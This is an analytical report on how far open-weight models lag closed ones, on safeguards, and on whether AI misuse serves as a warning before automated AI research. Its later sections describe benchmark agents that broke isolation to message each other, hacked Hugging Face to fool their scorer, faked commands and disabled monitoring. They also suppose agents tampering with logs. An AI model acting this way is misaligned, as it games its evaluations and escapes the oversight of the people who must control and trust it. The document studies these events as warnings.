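Theft could bypass all of these steps. Delaney and colleagues think an outsider would probably find an internal model no easier to steal than a public one. But insiders could leak it, and some staff use versions without the public version's safety filters. A state with a spy in the right job might have almost no access lag.

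### How far behind open-weight models are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared the general ability of open and closed models, as did Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, looked only at cyber ability, which is also the subject of AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

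| Estimate | Ability | Open-weight models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | General | The best since January | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Raschka measures how far an open-weight model lags by finding the first day a public closed model had matched its score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, only because 29 more days had passed. The 93-day figure is the age of the best freely available ability on that date. The 64-day figure is a better measure of the access lag, because people who wanted this level of ability without a company's safeguards had to wait that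 long after it first became public.

The estimates for October and December differ partly because they measure different abilities in different models. Lee and Barry published theirs before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out. The best open-weight model on their cyber index was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, which scored 160. That put it between GPT-5.4, which scored 157 in March, and GPT-5.5, which scored 162 in April. The best closed models had reached 171 by October. Mantell and Stewart caution that some of these scores rest on only a few tests. Moonshot also removed hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, so the model could be three months behind in general ability and further behind in hacking.

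Public benchmarks may make open-weight models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* found, across 17 benchmarks, that open models lagged by 4 to 6 months on the public ones and 8 to 10 months on those with private questions. When Epoch AI gave six models realistic tasks from its own work, the open-weight ones struggled even with well-defined tasks. A criminal who wants an agent for months of messy work may therefore have to wait longer than the cyber estimates suggest.

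Raschka's estimate and Lee and Barry's both count from the day a closed model becomes public, so neither includes the gap between internal and public models. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If Anthropic had a model as good as Kimi K3.1 Pro six weeks before it released one, the full delay was 106 days rather than 64. If the internal period was as long as GPT-4's, the full delay was about eight months. Adding six weeks to Lee and Barry's estimate for hacking also gives about eight months.

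### The unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI

The internal part of the delay may be growing. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios in November, is based on more than two dozen people familiar with the two companies' internal debates. They said both companies had unreleased models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely.

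Some staff think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage.

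These accounts are anonymous and don't quantify the gap. At the current pace, a model six weeks ahead of the public ones would have a time horizon about 30% longer, and a model six months ahead would have one about three times as long. "Far more powerful" sounds closer to the six-month gap. There is also some public evidence that the gap is large, since an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

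If the companies did keep their best models internal, criminals would have to wait until a less cautious developer caught up. That could take longer than it does now, because developers can currently learn from public models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, and they couldn't do this with a model they can't query. It isn't clear how much this would slow them down. DoNews' *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, a Chinese opinion column, describes how Chinese developers went quiet for about two months after American companies strengthened their defences against distillation, which suggested that they had depended on it. Moonshot then released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a strong model that suggests the defences hadn't stopped Chinese progress, though one model doesn't settle the question.

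Companies also lose customers by withholding a good model. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that a company might keep its best models to itself if it were well ahead of the others. In *AI 2027*, the leading company can do this because it only has to release products slightly better than its rivals'. Today's public models are much closer together. On Epoch AI's general index in October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored 169, GPT-6.1 Sol 168 and Gemini 4 Argon 166. A company that withheld its next model for long would probably lose business, unless its rivals withheld theirs too.

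### Safeguards, identity checks and selective release

Safeguards on public models delay long misuse campaigns much more than the quick attacks that agents are already good at. Suppose a company has a 5% chance each day of noticing an attacker and closing the account. A one-day attack escapes notice 95% of the time, but a campaign that uses the same account for 90 days has about a 1% chance of lasting. The attacker can open new accounts, but every ban interrupts the work and gives investigators evidence to study.

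Identity checks work similarly. A company can reserve its models' strongest hacking abilities for customers who prove who they are, and watch that smaller group more closely. Criminals already run AI on stolen cloud accounts, so they could presumably steal a verified account too. The checks would slow criminals down but probably wouldn't stop the most determined.

Selective release gives defenders a short time to fix weaknesses before others gain the same abilities. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it warned that such abilities would soon spread. According to Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, had concluded by late June that it was no longer possible to limit these abilities to benign users. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models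 & cyber risks?*, considers GLM-5.3 the first open-weight model to reach Mythos Preview's level. Lee and Barry's index scores it slightly lower, at 160 to Mythos Preview's 165. By either judgment, defenders had roughly half a year before an open-weight model matched or nearly matched Mythos Preview.

None of these measures works on an open-weight model once somebody has downloaded it. Users don't even need to tamper with GLM-5.2 to get its help, since it refused none of the hacking or risky biology tasks in an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

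### Removing hacking from the training data

Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro less dangerous before releasing its weights. The model's hacking ability had risen steadily during training, which Moonshot traced to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both, kept the ordinary coding tasks, and compared the result with a version given the full training (Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

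The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model got the source code, a short hint and the finished program, and had to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. It solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts with the security material and 81% without it. The previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). All the figures come from Moonshot's own test.

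The removal undid about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. Moonshot released the two models roughly three months apart, so if the score rose steadily in between, the removal set it back by about two weeks. The real delay may be somewhat longer, because the last few points on a test are usually the hardest to gain. But attackers could also use the open-weight model DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7% by Moonshot's count, so Moonshot's caution deprived them of at most the 4.8 points between 85.7% and 90.5%.

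Most of the hacking ability remained, as one would expect if it comes largely from skill at coding. That makes it hard to release a model that is excellent at coding but bad at hacking.

Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid releasing an open-weight model that extended what AI could do in hacking, a more modest goal than making the model safe. It said Kimi K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. If every open-weight developer followed that rule, open-weight releases could never cut the access lag for hacking below three months. But nobody outside Moonshot can check the comparison, and other developers have no obligation to follow the rule.

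### Attackers can manage with less

AI companies have a lot of computing power and a strong reason to use it for research. Toner and colleagues expect competition to push them to automate that research as fast as they can. Delaney and colleagues add that companies may become reluctant to release a model that speeds up research, since it would help their competitors too. The companies' head start could therefore grow just as research automation gets close.

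But criminals aren't trying to build the best AI in the world, and they can make money with a model that is half a year old. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that had been published but hadn't yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases for about \$1,000 each. An attacker would still have to get people to visit a malicious website.

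Running the largest open-weight models takes more than a home computer. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 2.8 trillion parameters, so even at half a byte each the weights take up 1.4 terabytes. Just holding them in memory would take 18 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each. If each chip rents for \$3 an hour, the total cost is about \$1,300 a day, which a criminal group could afford and which would be negligible for an AI company. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that smaller models, able to run on a consumer graphics card, match the frontier within a year or less.

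States have more options than criminals, including spies, their own data centres and domestic AI developers. They also have experienced hackers. Booz Allen Hamilton argues that the danger depends on the whole system, including the scaffold and tools as well as the model. A skilled state unit might therefore get more out of an open-weight model than a criminal would out of a newer one.

Even with access, attackers need time to prepare. More than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, Lambert saw little public evidence that much had changed, and wrote that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview had leaked. A few weeks later, there was a wave of critical software flaws and reported hacks that some people called "Black October". Lambert largely stood by his view but said he was nervous about it.

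In the earlier calculation of warning time, these delays add up to ten months: six weeks of internal use, six and a half months until open-weight models catch up, and an assumed two months of preparation. At the current pace, time horizons grow about sevenfold in that time. So if a kind of misuse needs less than a seventh of the horizon that automated research needs, it comes first even when attackers rely on open-weight models. Attackers who can get around the safeguards on a public closed model face a delay of only three and a half months, so misuse then comes first if it needs less than about half the horizon.

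Attacks on many weak targets clearly fall below both limits. A campaign that has to survive for months against alert opponents may exceed at least one of them, and in that case the companies' head start could determine the order.

### Reporting what internal models can do

Keeping a model internal prevents some early misuse, but it also hides what the model can do. Outsiders learn about AI mostly by using it, testing it and investigating the people who abuse it. Toner and colleagues warn that research could speed up enormously in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems operate outside the company. In that case, a government waiting for misuse would see very little of it, partly because the companies had been careful about access to their models.

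One remedy is for companies to report on their models whether or not they release them. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that companies should publish their highest internal benchmark scores every three months. Companies now usually publish scores when they launch a product. She thought that would be fine if they also guaranteed that they had no unreleased model that was much better.

Cotra doubted that benchmark scores alone would lead anyone to sound the alarm, since models soon reach the top of each test and researchers replace it with a harder one. She also wanted to know what share of code changes were both mostly written and mostly reviewed by AI, because that shows how much authority a company has handed over. She thought the clearest sign would be a company making discoveries faster than before, though it would come late. She wanted companies to disclose their most worrying safety incidents,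 such as a model lying about something important and covering up the logs.

Delaney and colleagues propose that a company write a risk report whenever it starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. The company would have to argue that this use is safe, with evidence about what the model could do, whether it might have harmful goals and what opportunities it would have to cause harm. The report would cover malicious employees in the same way. The part about employees would go to regulators in confidence, since a published list of defences would help anyone trying to get past them.

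California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act already require frontier developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, and to report on those risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule. But the laws set no minimum standard for the plans. Toner and colleagues observed in January that the early transparency laws didn't focus on signs of research automation, so the public still depended on what companies chose to disclose.

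Companies have reasons to resist going further. Reporting fast progress would invite rivals to copy them, and reporting slow progress would put off investors. Cotra suggested that a third party could combine the companies' figures and publish an anonymous total, but there are so few leading companies that people might guess whose figures were whose.

Companies might be more willing to confide in a government agency, and Cotra thought that would be better than telling nobody, but she still preferred publication. An agency with 10 or even 50 people might not interpret the evidence quickly enough or be confident enough to raise the alarm. Published figures could also persuade sceptical experts such as Narayanan. Staff might leak the news anyway, but she didn't think rumours at San Francisco parties could influence policy in Washington, London or Brussels as much as official figures could.

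## Whether early misuse works as a warning

The hacking campaigns of autumn 2026 came early, but early misuse works as a warning only if people notice it and respond to the right danger.

### Eight criteria

The 2026 LessWrong essay on warning shots for existential risk sets out what such an event needs if it is to lead to effective action:

1. Likely: the event is plausible, given what people know now.
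2. Timely: it happens while people can still prevent something worse.
3. Visceral: it makes a strong impression.
4. Sudden: the harm arrives over a short period, so that people experience it as a single moment.
5. Unexpected: it surprises people enough to make them reconsider what they believe.
6. Attributed to AI: people think AI caused it, whether or not they are right.
7. Backlash: it turns people against further AI development instead of making them want more of it.
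8. Response available: somebody has already worked out a policy and is in a position to argue for it.

The late-misuse argument is about the second criterion. Misuse could come years before automated research and still fail most of the others.

Few events will meet all eight criteria. If an event had an independent 80% chance of meeting each one, it would meet all of them with probability $0.8^8 \approx 0.17$. In reality the criteria are correlated. For example, an attack that shut down hospitals would be visceral, and for the same reason more likely to cause a backlash.

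### Three kinds of misuse

The essay applies its criteria to cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, but not to influence campaigns or markets. This is roughly how the three compare:

| Criterion | Cyberattack on infrastructure | Covert influence campaign | Market disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | Yes | Yes, though most would be small | Yes in small markets, less so in large ones |
| Timely | Probably | Perhaps, but confirmation could come late | Unclear |
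| Visceral | Yes, if a service stops | No | Only if many people lose money |
| Sudden | Yes | No | Yes |
| Unexpected | Only if unusually severe | No | Partly, since crashes are familiar |
| Attributed to AI | Often | Often disputed | Difficult |
| Backlash against AI development | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Response available | Yes for security, less so for AI development | Mostly removal of accounts | Mostly trading rules |

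Technical sophistication does little to make a cyberattack memorable. In 2015 hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians, but it was restored within hours and the attack made little impression outside the security field. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the south-eastern United States. They never touched the pipeline's controls, but the company stopped pumping, and drivers queued for petrol. An attack by agents would probably have to interrupt something people use every day to get as much attention as the Colonial Pipeline attack, and none of the campaigns described earlier is known to have done that.

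A covert influence campaign is the least effective warning because it has no obvious moment of harm, its effects are hard to prove, and people have expected such campaigns for years.

A market crash caused by AI agents would be sudden and could hurt millions of savers. But markets crash for many reasons, and investigators might need months to establish that agents were responsible. By then regulators would probably have blamed particular trading firms and changed the trading rules. A manipulator who stuck to hundreds of tiny cryptocurrencies might never cause a crash that anyone else noticed.

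### Habituation and misplaced blame

Repeated harm can make people less alarmed. Suppose agents breach 100 companies one autumn, 200 the next spring and 400 the autumn after that. The number quadruples in a year, but no single month looks like a turning point. The LessWrong essay calls this "frog boiling" and describes it as a real risk for cyberattacks, which were common before agents existed.

Frequent emergencies can also crowd out longer-term questions. In *The Silent Consensus*, Ball (2026) describes the "Black October" disclosures of software flaws as one urgent matter that will be followed by another the next month. Ball, who works at OpenAI but was giving his own views, expects much of what is now called AI policy to be made during such emergencies.

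People may also fail to blame AI for an attack it helped carry out. An attacker's speed sometimes reveals that AI agents were involved, and an AI company may have records of the conversations, unless the attacker used an open-weight model. In July 2026 a cyberattack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota, and according to the essay, nobody had yet confirmed whether AI played a part. If a hostile state turned off a city's water during an international crisis, people would direct most of their anger at that state, no matter how much of the work its AI agents had done.

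People might also make the opposite mistake and blame AI for an attack that human hackers carried out by hand. By the essay's criteria, that could still be a successful warning, since what counts is what people believe. But if the truth came out later, people might take the next warning less seriously.

### More AI as the remedy

After the Chinese spying campaign of 2025, Anthropic argued for continuing to develop models that people could misuse in this way. It said the abilities that help attackers also make its models crucial for defence.

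OpenAI responded to the events of summer 2026 in a similar way. In *The Defender's Window*, its president, Brockman, used the Hugging Face break-in to argue that every company has serious hidden flaws and must fix them before attackers find them. OpenAI's letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense* urged a worldwide effort to fix such flaws while there was still time. According to an OpenAI defence guide that also cites the break-in, the letter had 156 signatories. Gizmodo's *The Solution to AI Doing Bad Cybercrimes Is Even More AI* was sarcastic about Brockman's message but conceded that he might be right about attackers outpacing human defenders.

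Brockman's advice is sensible. If agents can search every company's software for flaws, companies need their own agents to search it first. But OpenAI sells such agents, so it benefits when customers conclude that they need more AI.

This reaction could make automated research arrive sooner. Pachocki, quoted in Willison (2026), sees the need for defensive systems as the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly, though he adds that this must not become an excuse for recklessness. A wave of cyberattacks would strengthen the argument for speed.

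This may have a limit. If attacks kept disrupting daily life despite AI defences, the public might stop believing that the defences worked. According to the LessWrong essay, people would eventually refuse to tolerate the disruption, but by then the attacks would have done a lot of damage.

### Why warnings may be common

Visible failures before a catastrophe now seem more likely than older arguments about AI risk often assumed, according to the Effective Altruism Forum essay on preparing for warning shots. Those arguments expected everything to seem fine until it was too late. But companies replace their models frequently, so a model that expected its goals to change might attempt something harmful before it was capable of succeeding. Models' abilities are also uneven. A model that is very good at breaking into networks but poor at judging its own limits may start an operation it can't finish,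 and a criminal using it may do the same. If progress slows or stalls, there is more time for such failures to happen in public.

The recorded hacking campaigns support this, since investigators learned about several of them through the attackers' own mistakes.

If partial failures are common, no single one has to be a very good warning. Take ten events, each with the 17% chance of success calculated above. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

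$$1 - (1 - 0.17)^{10} \approx 0.84$$

But if people get used to these events, so that each is half as likely as the one before it to work as a warning, the chance that at least one of the ten does falls to about 30%. That chance therefore depends heavily on whether a run of small failures makes people more alarmed or less.

The Effective Altruism Forum essay argues that it is worth deciding in advance how to interpret an ambiguous event, because people might respond well or badly. It doesn't claim that warnings are likely or would be enough. One danger in planning for warnings is that it gives people a reason to exaggerate weak evidence, which could make them less credible when they have strong evidence.

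### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

The clearest warning of 2026 came when OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face without any criminal directing them. On July 8, OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data. Cotra, who helped investigate the incident, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face* that 30% to 40% of the tasks had probably been made impossible by mistake. OpenAI had trained the agents to keep trying even when a task looked hopeless.

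Many of the agents looked for ways to cheat. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report by METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, discovered a way to leave each other messages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

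Within hours the agents could generate the right answer to any task. But they believed the automated scorer would also check how they had got it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the benchmark didn't include this check, so they could have cheated by just submitting the answers.

The agents recognised that the attack was out of bounds and unethical but joined in anyway to help the others. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, an agent faked commands, appearing to run one but actually running another.

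The investigation had significant limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, focused on July 7 to 13, and couldn't run experiments on the main model involved because OpenAI had cut off access to it. They didn't examine the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could redact anything not already public, though they say their report notes every important redaction.

The incident meets most of the criteria for a warning shot. It was sudden, it happened before anyone had fully automated AI research, and nobody could dispute AI's role, because OpenAI announced it. It was less visceral for most people, who didn't lose any service they used, although Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). How unexpected it was depends on the audience. Patel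 thought people in AI safety had stayed fairly calm because they had been predicting something similar, while he and others were shocked.

The public also found out partly by luck. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI didn't know at the time that its agents were hacking Hugging Face. If the agents had looked for clues only inside OpenAI's network, no outside company would have been a victim, and OpenAI might have had less reason to disclose anything.

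This is why Cotra told Patel that it "might be the clearest warning shot we ever get for loss of control". The agents were skilled enough to do something alarming, but they did not seem to try to hide it from people. Cotra expects later agents to pay much more attention to human observers. They might secretly take over some of a company's computing power or corrupt the training data for its next models, without attacking an outsider. They might also tamper with the logs that investigators would need.

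She also worries about bad responses. After the incident there was a lot of pressure to stop testing models' hacking skills, which she thinks would only hide the problem. Some people in Washington suggested punishing the model, but that could make things worse, since agents had become desperate partly because training punished them for failing impossible tasks.

### Responses that cite the incident

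OpenAI's own response is the easiest to trace. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, August 18, 2026) attributes the slowdown to the incident and to early evidence that OpenAI's Astra model might be Critical for hacking. OpenAI immediately paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold at publication.

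OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at Sol's level or above use tools. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors.

According to The Decoder, METR called for companies to log such incidents systematically and for independent researchers to investigate the worst ones, or at least review the findings.

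California began investigating OpenAI after the attack and sued on November 16. Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He wants a court to declare OpenAI a public nuisance, order it to change its practices and make it give up profits from them. The state considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

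*California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes Bonta describing the hack as one of "80 known incidents". The lawsuit also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents inside the company had been able to disable their monitoring. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The court hasn't ruled on these claims, but the case could affect how companies develop models internally, whereas better cyber defence would not.

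### Responses that came later

Other changes followed the incident, but it isn't clear that they resulted from it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI slowed its work on Astra on August 7 because of the model's test results. OpenAI pointed out that Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. The company was responding to a warning from testing, a kind of warning that even Narayanan was willing to consider and that doesn't require anyone to be harmed first.

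The *Pacing the Frontier* letter, which appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, has more than a thousand signatories and probably took longer than a week to organise. Anthropic had already called, on June 4, for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. The letter is also about a different danger, the automation of AI development. In its endorsement, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI says that AI may one day speed up frontier model development so much that the world has to set the pace.

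The incident probably added to the support for slowing down. Altman said afterwards that companies might have to slow down to give society time to "harden around some of these new capability levels". According to Axios, this is difficult because a company that slows down alone could lose to its competitors, and because American companies and policymakers fear losing their lead to China.

In November, Pachocki proposed industry-wide limits on AI development, with a shared measure of how well models predict text (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Brockman, argued for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman say this is needed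 to preserve people's freedom and their control over the future. That concern is much broader than hacking, and the fact that the proposal came four months after the incident doesn't establish that the incident led to it.

The proposal doesn't bind anyone yet. Downes (2026), in the commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses it as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That may be too harsh, since a movable limit can still slow a company down if someone else decides when it moves. But the criticism is fair if companies set their own thresholds and judge their own safeguards.

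### Which danger people respond to

The Hugging Face incident showed that agents could break into a real company, which matters to anyone worried about criminals. It also showed that hundreds of agents could organise their own research. They divided the work of fooling the scorer into projects, assigned tasks and built on each other's results for days, inside a company that didn't realise what they were doing. This second danger is much closer than the break-in to what could go wrong once AI automates research.

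The calls for better cyber defence deal with the first danger. OpenAI's new monitoring and its pause in training deal partly with the second, but OpenAI continued to automate more of its research. In early September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents were producing more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers worked.

Ordinary misuse is even weaker evidence about research automation. If criminals launched ten more campaigns like the one in September, governments would have strong reasons to make companies fix their software faster, but they would still know almost nothing about how close an AI company was to replacing its researchers.
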